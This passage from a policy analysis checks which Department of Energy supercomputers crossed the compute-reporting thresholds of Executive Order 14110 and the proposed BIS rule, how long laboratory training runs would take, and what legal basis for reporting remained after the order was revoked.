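The cluster threshold concerns a theoretical maximum, which anyone can calculate from a machine's specifications:

**number of chips × peak operations per second per chip**

The peak has to be for a stated precision. The proposed rule also required it to be "without sparsity", which excludes the doubling that some chips achieve by skipping zeros.

TOP500 lists 9,066,176 cores for Frontier, counting both the cores of its CPUs and the compute units of its AI chips. Each node has one 64-core CPU and four AMD MI250X AI chips, each with 220 compute units according to AMD, so a node counts as 64 + (4 × 220) = 944 cores. Dividing the total by 944 gives 9,604 nodes, or 38,416 AI chips, with no remainder, which suggests that the method is right.

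AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The calculation is then:

38,416 × 3.83 × 10^14 ≈ 1.47 × 10^19 operations per second

This is 14.7 exaflops, about a seventh of the threshold. DOE would have needed nearly seven Frontiers to reach it.

Counting operations at lower precision does not raise Frontier's total, because AMD lists the same speed for the MI250X with 8-bit and 4-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. AMD also lists no faster speed with sparsity. Frontier was therefore below the threshold on any reading of the Order or the proposed rule.

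### The peak speeds of the six machines

The same method works for the other machines, although the number of chips in Lux is an estimate. The table gives speeds in exaflops, without sparsity, and leaves out the CPUs, which contribute far less.

| Machine | AI chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 14.7 | 14.7 (integers only) | 14.7 (integers only) |
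| Aurora | 63,744 Intel Max Series | 53.5 | 107 (integers only) | None listed |
| El Capitan | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44.1 | 88.3 | None listed |
| Lux | About 3,200 to 4,000 AMD MI355X | 8 to 10 | 16 to 20 | 32 to 40 |
| Equinox | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 25 | 50 | 100 or 150 |
| Solstice | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 250 | 500 | 1,000 or 1,500 |

At 16-bit precision, only Solstice is over 100 exaflops. Large models were usually trained at that precision when President Biden signed the Order, so it is a natural choice for a threshold about AI training.

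But the Order refers to a "theoretical maximum", which is a reason to use the fastest kind of arithmetic that can train a model. By late 2024, developers could train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for much of the training of its V3 model. Training with 4-bit numbers was still experimental. On this reading, a cluster could cross the threshold without new hardware because researchers had learned to train with shorter numbers.

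### Aurora and 8-bit integers

Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six AI chips each, according to Goto and colleagues, which makes 63,744 chips. It exceeds the threshold only if 8-bit integer operations count.

The Order's cluster threshold refers to integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which supports counting 8-bit integer operations. But the operations also have to be for training AI, and developers mostly use 8-bit integers to run finished models. Floating-point numbers suit training better because it involves both very small and large adjustments to the weights, and they cover a much wider range than integers of the same length. The specifications for Aurora's chips list no 8-bit floating-point mode, so training a large model on Aurora would normally use 16-bit numbers, at a peak of 53.5 exaflops.

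Researchers have trained some models with 8-bit integers, so Argonne could not have called such training impossible. To avoid reporting, an owner would have had to argue that the threshold covers only arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. This reading seems more sensible, since the threshold was intended to find clusters that could train very large models, but the word "integer" makes it harder to defend.

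Even on the integer count, Aurora exceeds the threshold by only 7 percent. Intel lists 8,192 8-bit operations per core per clock cycle, and the advertised speed requires all 128 cores in each GPU to run at 1.6 billion cycles per second. Below about 1.5 billion, the whole machine would fall under 100 exaflops. It could also fall under if only part of it counted. The 9,500 nodes that Goto and colleagues used for their lower-precision benchmark have a combined integer peak of about 96 exaflops.

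Argonne could hardly have relied on either point, though, because a theoretical maximum normally assumes the highest clock speed and includes every connected node, whether or not any single job uses them all.

### El Capitan and sparsity

El Capitan's MI300A chips combine CPU cores and AI hardware. According to AMD, each chip has 24 CPU cores and 228 compute units, or 252 in all. TOP500 lists 11,340,000 cores for the machine, which works out to exactly 45,000 chips. The machine's theoretical 64-bit speed, which TOP500 lists as 2.82 exaflops, supports this count. At AMD's 64-bit rating, the compute units in 45,000 chips would supply 2.76 exaflops, and the CPU cores plausibly supply the rest.

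Unlike Aurora, El Capitan supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so its 8-bit speed is relevant to training. That speed is 88.3 exaflops without sparsity, 12 percent below the threshold. El Capitan would need about 6,000 more chips to reach the threshold.

With sparsity, AMD's 8-bit rating doubles to 3,922 trillion operations per second per chip, which puts El Capitan at about 177 exaflops. The 16-bit speed also doubles, but only to 88.3 exaflops. El Capitan therefore reaches the threshold only if one counts 8-bit operations with sparsity.

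The case for counting sparsity is weak. The doubling works only when half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them. Developers can sometimes arrange this in a finished model by removing its least important weights. During ordinary training, most of the weights are not zero and keep changing, so the chip has much less to skip. This is presumably why BIS proposed to exclude sparsity.

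However, the Order contains no such exclusion, and 177 exaflops is a theoretical maximum that the manufacturer publishes. If BIS had sent the laboratory's contractor a survey with the Order's wording, a cautious lawyer might have advised reporting El Capitan. Its existence and location were public, so the contractor would have had little reason to risk leaving it out.

The machine was slightly smaller while the Order was in force. In November 2024 it had 11,039,616 "combined CPU and GPU cores", according to insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024), which works out to 43,808 chips. That lowers its 8-bit speed to 85.9 exaflops without sparsity and 172 with it, so it still reaches the Order's 100-exaflop threshold only if sparsity is counted.

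### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

Lux has the lowest 16-bit speed of the six machines. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, identifies Lux's chips as the MI355X but does not give the number of chips in the headline or summary.

Two public figures allow an estimate of how many chips Lux has. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, which 400 nodes could supply by running nonstop. AMD mounts these chips eight to a board, so 400 nodes with one board each would have 3,200 chips. Lux's advertised AI speed of 20 exaflops would take about 4,000 chips at AMD's 8-bit rating, enough to supply the node-hours even with some downtime. Even with 4,000 chips, 4-bit numbers and sparsity, the specifications in AMD's brochure give about 81 exaflops, so Lux is below the threshold under either estimate.

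#### The advertised 2,200 exaflops

NVIDIA advertised Equinox and Solstice as having a combined 2,200 exaflops of AI performance, 22 times the cluster threshold. Together they are to have 110,000 Blackwell chips, so the advertised figure equals 20 petaflops (0.02 exaflops) per chip.

That number matches the fastest speed in NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, a module with two Blackwell chips. NVIDIA rates the module at 40 petaflops for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, or 20 per chip. The advertised total therefore assumes both the lowest precision and sparsity. The same 110,000 chips have these speeds under other assumptions:

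| Assumption | Both systems | Equinox alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity, as advertised | 2,200 exaflops | 200 exaflops |
| 4-bit without sparsity, GB200 | 1,100 exaflops | 100 exaflops |
| 8-bit without sparsity | 550 exaflops | 50 exaflops |
| 16-bit without sparsity | 275 exaflops | 25 exaflops |

Equinox's share of the advertised speed is twice the threshold, but its 16-bit speed is only a quarter of the threshold. Someone who relied only on NVIDIA's announcement to decide whether to report Equinox could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

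#### Which Blackwell chip Equinox uses

At 4-bit precision, whether Equinox reached the threshold depends on the exact chip, which the Department of Energy did not specify when it announced the system. Argonne National Laboratory illustrated its version of the announcement with a picture of a B200, but NVIDIA sells that chip in several forms. As a separate module, it runs at about 9 petaflops without sparsity, which would put Equinox at 90 exaflops. But 110,000 of these modules would have a combined advertised speed of 1,980 exaflops instead of 2,200, so the GB200 or its successor is more likely.

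With the GB200, Equinox has a 4-bit speed of exactly 100 exaflops, or 10^20 operations per second. That would have met the Order's threshold but not the proposed rule's, which required "more than" 10^20. With the GB200's successor, the GB300, Equinox would exceed both thresholds at 150 exaflops, based on the 15 petaflops per chip calculated from NVIDIA's specifications.

Solstice would exceed the threshold with any version of the Blackwell chip. With 100,000 chips, it would reach two and a half times the threshold using 16-bit numbers and no sparsity.

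### Whether the networks were fast enough

To count as a cluster, the machines also needed a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) under the Order, or 300 Gbit/s under the proposed rule.

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan use Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Slingshot-11 network. A standard Slingshot-11 link carries 200 Gbit/s, so all three machines met the Order's networking condition. Whether they met the proposed condition depends on how one counts bandwidth.

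Under the proposed rule, none of the three machines would have been a cluster if each link counts separately, because 200 Gbit/s is below the speed threshold. Goto and colleagues describe eight network cards in each Aurora node, which together carry 1,600 Gbit/s. Frontier and El Capitan nodes have four, for a total of 800 Gbit/s per node. All three machines are well above the threshold if a node's links are counted together.

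Counting each link separately fits how engineers usually describe networks. They would call Slingshot-11 a 200-gigabit network however many cards each node had. It would also explain why BIS chose 300 Gbit/s, which falls between two common generations of equipment, at 200 and 400 Gbit/s. But training depends on how quickly data can get in and out of a node, and eight slower links can carry as much data as several faster ones. If links were counted separately, someone could have avoided reporting, with little loss of speed, by buying more 200-gigabit links instead of fewer 400-gigabit ones.

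How BIS counted network links could have mattered more than any question about precision. If BIS had counted links separately, Aurora would have been exempt even if 8-bit integer operations counted toward the threshold. The newer NVIDIA systems are less likely to be affected, because Blackwell clusters generally use links of 400 Gbit/s or more.

Two neighboring supercomputers with separate names might also have counted as one cluster if they had a fast enough connection, because a cluster included everything "transitively connected" at the required speed. Together, Aurora and Equinox would reach only about 79 exaflops at 16 bits, which is below the threshold. At 8 bits they would exceed it, reaching 157 with Aurora's integer operations included. A fast enough connection between Equinox and Solstice would also make Equinox part of a cluster over the threshold, since Solstice exceeds it alone.

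### What the machines achieve in practice

The second TOP500 benchmark, HPL-MxP, uses arithmetic closer to that of AI than the main one does. The computer first solves the equations at lower precision and then improves the answer in repeated steps (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). In the Aurora run, the AI chips did most of the calculations on 16-bit numbers, and the CPUs restored 64-bit accuracy.

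The table compares the June 2026 results with the theoretical maximum at 16 bits. The main ranking's top ten did not change between June and November, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

| Machine | HPL, 64-bit (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Theoretical 16-bit maximum (exaflops) | HPL-MxP as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
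| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 14.7 | 77% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 53.5 | 22% |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 44.1 | 38% |

None of the measured speeds is more than about a sixth of the threshold. These speeds would not have excused anyone from reporting, because the Order and the proposed rule both used the theoretical maximum. But the theoretical maximum is a crude measure. Aurora's 16-bit maximum is more than three and a half times Frontier's, yet the two machines got almost the same measured score.

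Part of Aurora's shortfall arises because the benchmark ran on only 9,500 of its 10,624 nodes. The benchmark also involves solving equations, which differs from training a model, so the gap might be smaller in a training run. Still, Aurora came closer than Frontier did to a reporting duty largely because of speeds it does not reach on this benchmark.

Still, BIS had a good reason to prefer theoretical speeds, because owners can calculate them before a machine is built, whereas a measured speed depends on the software and the engineers' effort. An owner could also have kept a cluster below a measured threshold by running the test badly.

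### Which machines were over the threshold, then and now

TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot Frontier and Aurora follow behind* lists Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan in the November 2024 ranking, so the Energy Department had all three before President Trump revoked the Order in January 2025. Lux, Equinox and Solstice came later.

| Machine | In place while the Order was in force | Running in December 2026 | Over the threshold |
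|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aurora | Yes | Yes | Only if 8-bit integers count |
| El Capitan | Yes | Yes | Only at 8 bits with sparsity |
| Lux | No | Yes | No |
| Equinox | No | Unconfirmed | At 4 bits, depending on the chip, or if sparsity counts |
| Solstice | No | Unconfirmed | Yes, once complete |

DOE had two reportable clusters on the broadest reading of the Order, but none on the reading that best fits how developers train large models.

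The proposed rule would probably not have covered any of the three older machines either. It excluded El Capitan because it did not count performance gained from sparsity, and it might have excluded Aurora because of that machine's network. Read literally, it also excluded any cluster already in place when it took effect, which would have included both El Capitan and Aurora.

Which Energy Department machines had reached the threshold by December 2026 depends mainly on Equinox and Solstice. DOE expected Equinox to be delivered during 2026 and gave no date for Solstice in its announcement. Neither system had entered near the top of the November 2026 list, where the highest-placed newcomer was a South Korean machine in 12th place, with 0.34 exaflops. This is weak evidence that they are not running, because owners choose whether to submit a machine, and Blackwell chips are much better at AI training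 than at the 64-bit arithmetic that determines the ranking.

None of the machines known to be running exceeds the threshold at 16 bits. Solstice would be the first in the table to do so. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), two more large machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, are due to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. They will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but the announcement does not include the chip counts needed to calculate their speeds.

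## Whether a laboratory training run could reach the model thresholds

A machine below the cluster threshold can still train a model using more than 10^26 operations if it runs long enough. The Energy Department's machines would need between about two weeks and most of a year.

### How long a run would take

The calculation is simple:

**time = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization)**

Utilization has to be measured in actual runs, since a machine's specifications give only its peak speed. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, measured utilization at Oak Ridge. Their test runs reached 38 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36 percent for 175 billion and 32 percent for one trillion.

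Larger models tend to use a smaller share of the chips' peak speed because developers have to split them among more chips. The Oak Ridge team calculated that a trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training. Each of Frontier's AI chips works as two processors with 64 gigabytes apiece, so one copy of the model fills more than 200 processors. These processors spend part of their time exchanging intermediate results. If each group of processors holds a few of the model's layers, the groups with the last layers also sit idle until results reach them from the earlier groups.

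A model that passes 10^26 operations would probably be large, so 32 percent is the most suitable of the three figures. For Frontier, the sum is:

10^26 ÷ (1.47 × 10^19 × 0.32) ≈ 2.13 × 10^7 seconds, or 246 days

The table repeats the calculation for the other machines at the same utilization. It also covers the 10^23 threshold, which applies to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^23 operations |
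|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14.7 | 246 days | 5.9 hours |
| Equinox | 25 | 145 days | 3.5 hours |
| El Capitan | 44.1 | 82 days | 2 hours |
| Aurora | 53.5 | 68 days | 1.6 hours |
| Solstice | 250 | 14.5 days | 21 minutes |

These times are crude estimates because they apply Frontier's utilization to every machine. Aurora's is probably too short, since it reached only 22 percent of its 16-bit peak on the lower-precision TOP500 benchmark and would need 98 days at that rate. Solstice's may be too long. *Democratizing AI* (2025) compared chips on a single large matrix multiplication, which is about the easiest workload for them. Frontier's processors reached 65 percent of their advertised speed, while the NVIDIA chips in two other supercomputers reached 82 and 90 percent.

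Even if a training run on Frontier matched the 65 percent efficiency of that one multiplication, it would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations.

#### How much of a machine one project gets

Research projects normally receive far less than four months of a whole supercomputer. DOE's INCITE program awards node-hours rather than days of exclusive use. In 2026 it awarded a million node-hours on Aurora for materials models, which equals about four days of the entire machine. At 32 percent utilization, that is enough for 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the general threshold.

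The 246-day run on Frontier would take about 57 million node-hours. INCITE distributes 60 percent of Frontier's available time, or at most about 50 million node-hours a year, so a single run at the threshold would use more than a year of the program's time on that machine.

DOE could still decide to carry out such a run, since INCITE is its own program and does not cover El Capitan. But the run would take up El Capitan for 82 days, more than a fifth of a year, and the weapons laboratories need that time for simulations. Solstice seems to be the only machine on which a laboratory could fit in a run at the threshold without a major change of priorities, assuming that the corporate partners leave enough of the machine free.

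The published training runs used much smaller shares. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) used 184 of Frontier's nodes, about 2 percent of the machine.

### What researchers have trained on the laboratories' machines

The usual estimate of the computation used to train a standard language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. BIS proposed to count operations the same way.

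#### The tests on Frontier

The trillion-parameter model is the largest publicly known to have run on Frontier, and by this formula it could easily have been reportable. Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge calculated that training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. However, they were measuring speed and state that they did not aim to train their models to completion, so Oak Ridge did not cross the threshold despite the model's size.

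The largest speed tests used 3,072 processors, about 4 percent of the machine. At the measured speed, those processors would have needed about 17 years to perform 10^26 operations.

Other teams used Frontier to train much smaller models. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) describes MatGPT, a family of models for materials science that includes one with 1.7 billion parameters. Training that model on even four trillion tokens, more than a small scientific model would normally get, would take only about 4 × 10^22 operations.

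The *AstroMLab 3* team built its astronomy model by taking Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model released by Meta, and continuing its training on astronomy texts. The test in the proposed rule was whether a developer had conducted a training run above the threshold, so only the astronomers' own operations would have counted. The Order's interim threshold applied to the model, which could mean adding Meta's operations to theirs. The total would still have been well below 10^26, but for a laboratory that adapts a much larger company model, including the company's operations could determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

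#### AuroraGPT

Argonne's main effort is AuroraGPT, a planned series of general-purpose models for science. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported early on that scientists were training a version with one trillion parameters, at first on no more than 256 of Aurora's nodes. The models that followed were far smaller. ALCF (2025), the computing facility at Argonne, showed the training curve of a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens. The estimate for that run is:

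6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

This is less than a thousandth of the general threshold. In September 2025, *AuroraGPT* (Thakur 2025) described the project as internally funded Argonne research that would move gradually from seven billion parameters to 70 billion and beyond. Argonne was already running versions of the smaller model for its researchers.

ALCF's *AuroraGPT* gives a planned range of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, which would allow a much larger run. But a 400-billion-parameter model would need almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 20 times as many as the seven-billion-parameter model was trained on. With the same two trillion tokens, it would reach 4.8 × 10^24 operations.

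#### Intel's models on Aurora

The most detailed public account of training on Aurora comes from Intel, which made the machine's chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a family of five models called Mula. Four are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Mula-220B has 220 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token, so the estimate should use the smaller number.

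| Model | Parameters, total | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Estimated operations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Full training |
| Mula-1B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Full training |
| Mula-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Full training |
| Mula-20B | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | Scaling test |
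| Mula-100B | 100 billion | 7.6 billion | 100 billion | 4.6 × 10^21 | Scaling test |
| Mula-220B | 220 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | Scaling test |

Vooturi and colleagues stopped training the three largest models at 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that the software could handle them. As a result, the model with the most parameters took less computation than the one with the fewest. Training Mula-220B on all four trillion tokens would have taken about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about 1/400 of the general threshold.

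The hardware did somewhat more computation than the table suggests because, to save memory, the team discarded some intermediate results of the larger models and recalculated them when needed. Recalculating all such results would raise the six in the formula to eight. The proposed rule does not specify whether repeated computation counts, but an increase of a third would not bring any of these models near 10^26.

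Intel also ran Mula-220B on up to 1,024 nodes, almost a tenth of Aurora. At that size, the run kept about 90 percent of the speed per chip that it had on 32 nodes. This is encouraging for training large models there, but it does not measure utilization, because a run can be equally inefficient at both sizes.

Intel employees, not Argonne staff, trained Mula. If one of their runs had been large enough, Intel would probably have had to report it, even though the government owned the computer.

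### The Genesis Mission models

The Genesis Mission has made the government's plans more ambitious, but the government will not itself train the mission's best-known language model. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in August 2026 that Genesis-Science-1 would be the first in a new class of models whose weights anyone can download. The department is developing the model with Arcee AI, an American company. Arcee has obtained the computing power itself and will do the training, according to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). The national laboratories will supply scientific material, define research tasks and help evaluate the results.

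Under the proposed rule, Arcee would have been the party conducting the run. The laboratories act more like data suppliers and testers. In August, DOE was still inviting outside organizations to contribute training data, with further deadlines expected every three months.

DOE's announcement does not give the size of Genesis-Science-1, but Arcee's previous large model offers a rough guide. Arcee trained Trinity Large, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips for 33 days, according to The Decoder. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so the hardware could have done at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that time. At 32 percent utilization, the total is about 4.7 × 10^24. Genesis-Science-1 would need roughly 20 times as many operations to reach the general threshold.

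Trinity cost about $20 million, so a run of 10^26 operations at the same price and utilization would cost more than $400 million. The Genesis Mission's larger research awards are $6 million to $15 million over three years. A project with such an award could not buy such a run commercially, though it might get time on a DOE machine at no charge.

Most of the other announced models are specialized. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists teams working on models for nuclear fusion, the power grid, magnetic materials, and images made with X-rays or neutrons. Such models can be very useful without being large relative to the general threshold.

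The mission's models team also intends to build on industry's advances in AI. If that includes further training of companies' most powerful models, a laboratory could end up with a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, although the laboratory itself performed only a small fraction of them. The Order's wording might have covered this case, but the proposed rule would not have, because the laboratory's own run would be below the threshold.

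### How the laboratories compare with companies

BIS wrote in the Federal Register that virtually all models fell below the general threshold in September 2024, relying on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Two months earlier, Meta had released one of the largest models of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, which it said took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, about 450 times the estimate for AuroraGPT-7B. Argonne's researchers can use both models through the laboratory's own service, which also runs other companies' models.

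Companies passed the threshold soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 6,000 times as many as AuroraGPT-7B took. A run of that size would occupy all of Frontier for more than three years at 32 percent utilization, or all of Solstice for about 72 days. The largest companies have kept expanding their computing power since then, so the gap may well be wider in 2026.

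These company figures are estimates, since developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Even a tenfold error would leave the companies far ahead. The laboratories own machines that could train a model above the general threshold, but the leading companies' models used thousands of times more computation than the laboratories' known language models.

### The biological threshold

A laboratory could, however, cross the lower threshold with a run that nobody treated as exceptional. Frontier would need less than six hours and El Capitan about two. The million node-hours that INCITE awarded on Aurora would be enough to cross it almost 60 times.

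A biological model would not have to be enormous either. With ten billion parameters, it would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, which in a protein model usually stand for single amino acids. Training AuroraGPT-7B came within 16 percent of that number of operations. The model did not count as biological because its two trillion tokens came from Dolma, a collection of general text. But the run shows that Argonne can complete training at about this scale.

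There is little public evidence about actual biological models. An Argonne-led team used Aurora to train models for designing proteins before the machine opened to researchers, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). It is unclear how many operations this took. Speed records set during such work would not be enough to determine the total, since a machine can run very fast for a few minutes and still perform few operations.

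More biological models are coming. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists projects including one to expand the available database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it, and another to build tools for designing enzymes. The University of California San Diego and the University of Washington lead them, so the universities might conduct any large runs themselves. The RNA project also shows a weakness in the threshold's wording, because the shape of a molecule is not obviously "sequence data", even though a model trained on shapes may raise similar concerns.

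#### The separate survey

It is unclear whether BIS ever sent the separate survey it planned for biological models. It could have done so quietly, as it did not name the recipients of its January 2024 survey. It would have had a little over four months to send it, between the proposed rule and the end of the Order.

The Order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models applied from the start, so BIS could also have asked about those models in the January 2024 survey. But that survey went to companies developing potential dual-use foundation models, and a laboratory's protein model might not have met that definition. A model can be trained with more than 10^23 operations and still be too small and too specialized to meet it. If a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold, the lower threshold would have covered few of the specialized models it seems to have been intended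 for.

### Classified work

No government training run is publicly known to have crossed either threshold. This is fairly good evidence that no laboratory crossed the general threshold on Frontier or Aurora, because a run of that size would have displaced many outside researchers for months. It is much weaker evidence that no laboratory crossed the biological threshold, because a run of a few hours might attract no attention and the researchers might never publish the total computation used.

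Even less is publicly known about classified machines. El Capitan had been in the TOP500 ranking for only about two months when the Order ended. In its slightly smaller form at the time, it would have needed 84 days to perform 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 32 percent utilization. Using 8-bit numbers might have halved that, to about six weeks. Lawrence Livermore could therefore have had just enough time to complete such a run while the Order was in force, but only by giving nearly all of a new machine to a single model. That seems unlikely, although the Order also covered companies that intended to develop such a model, even if they had not yet used any computer time.

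The same reasoning cannot rule out a biological run, because one-tenth of El Capitan could pass 10^23 operations in less than a day. It also does not cover military or intelligence agencies, whose computers may not be publicly disclosed, or classified work on commercial clouds.

Since then the government has had more time and more reason to train models in secret. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the national challenges the White House announced for the Genesis Mission in July 2026 include speeding up the design of weapons systems and detecting biological threats early. The National Nuclear Security Administration is handling the security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism from the one DOE uses for open science. Some of that work may need only small or existing models, but the public cannot tell how large the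 other models are.

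## What reporting remained after the order was revoked

President Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, along with many other Biden-era directives, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He justified the revocations partly by criticizing diversity programs and border policy, which doesn't indicate his view of the AI reports. In March 2025 he notified Congress of the revocation in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

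Trump's revocation of the Order ended the Secretary of Commerce's instruction to collect reports on large models and clusters. It also ended the interim thresholds and the requirement to consult the Secretary of Energy about new ones. But the survey regulations remained in place, as did the Defense Production Act (DPA), which BIS had used to compel answers.

### Whether companies went on reporting

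The only known AI survey was a year old when the Order was revoked. The companies had presumably answered it by then, and answering one survey did not require them to send updates. Some may have kept sending BIS information after January 2025, but there is no public evidence of this, and it would be hard to find out because survey responses are confidential.

Some companies did give another part of the Commerce Department access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*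 (2026).

This access partly makes up for the loss of the test results that companies had to report under the Order. It may be more useful than those results, since government testers can look for problems that a company's own report leaves out. But access to a model does not reveal where a company's clusters are or what it plans to train next. None of the five companies runs a national laboratory, so the agreements do little to help track the government's own models.

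### The fate of the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have formally withdrawn its 2024 proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. In February 2026 an online tracker of Federal Register documents still listed it as a proposed rule, with no matching final rule. The tracker could have missed a withdrawal, but the regulations in force in June 2026 did not include the rule, so BIS had not put it into effect by then.

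A proposed rule has no legal force, so whether BIS withdrew this one or left it pending makes no difference to developers, though it could matter if BIS wanted to revive the rule. BIS had said it was using its DPA authority "to carry out its obligations under section 4.2(a)" of the Order, and those obligations no longer exist. BIS would need a new reason for collecting the reports, and would probably have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. It would also have to update its 2024 statement that virtually no model exceeded the threshold.

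### Whether BIS could survey AI developers without the Order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still survey AI developers, because its power to do so did not come from Executive Order 14110. In its 2024 notice, BIS traced that power to the Defense Production Act (DPA) and to Executive Order 13603, through which the President had delegated it to the Commerce Department. Trump left that delegation in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still described Executive Order 13603 as the basis for agencies' use of delegated DPA powers.

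The survey regulations also remained in effect. In the eCFR text of 10 June 2026, "person" still includes the federal government and its agencies, so BIS could send a survey to DOE under its own rules, although a court might well decide that Congress never gave BIS that power. BIS could survey a laboratory's operating contractor with much less legal risk.

The regulations limit what BIS could ask. They define a survey as a request for information that supports both an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". BIS could meet that condition by studying the American AI industry, but it would have a harder time justifying a questionnaire whose only purpose was to monitor one laboratory's training runs.

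The regulations also describe a letter that BIS sends to suppliers and customers of the industry it is studying. DOE is a major customer of AI chip makers, so a study of that industry would give BIS an ordinary reason to contact the department or its contractors.

A survey would be slower and less regular than the quarterly notices BIS had proposed, because BIS would have to prepare each one and get it approved. But BIS could compel companies to answer. The obstacle to using one is mainly political, because the administration has preferred to ask AI companies to cooperate.

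### The expiry of the Defense Production Act

The DPA is a temporary statute that Congress has to keep renewing. Most of the Act expired on 30 September 2025, while Congress was still debating its scope, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived it that November, but only until 30 January 2026. A defense law passed in December 2025 then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

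The next extension, in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, was even shorter. Most of the Act will now expire on 11 December 2026 unless the U.S. Congress acts again. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it took effect when the President signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The power to demand information may not end on the same day. The expiry date covers section 705, but under that section's own terms the power continues for two years after the Act stops being in effect. Those words would serve no purpose if section 705 ended with the rest of the Act. The better reading is therefore that BIS kept its survey power during the 2025 lapse, and would keep it until December 2028 if the Act expired in December 2026.

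A company could still challenge a survey sent during such a period. Section 705 covers information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, and a company might argue that there was little left to administer. BIS could answer that Congress expressly included studies of the industrial base in that section. BIS would have a stronger position if it sent the survey while the Act was fully in force.

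Congress could renew the Act for longer. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend it to 30 September 2031, and a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the President from obtaining sensitive personal information under the Act, which would hardly affect questions about computing clusters.

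The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill describes a broader definition of "national defense" but no change to the definition of "person", so the bill would apparently leave the dispute over federal agencies unresolved. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump returned to oversight of powerful AI models on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. By then new models could find software vulnerabilities much faster than earlier ones, and officials worried about attacks on critical infrastructure. The order asks companies to let the government examine certain models, called "covered frontier models", before release. Officials are to choose these models by testing how good they are at cyber operations.

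| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides information | Companies with large models, and anyone with a large cluster | Companies with covered frontier models |
| What triggers it | Amount of training computation, or cluster speed | Cyber capability, measured by a classified process |
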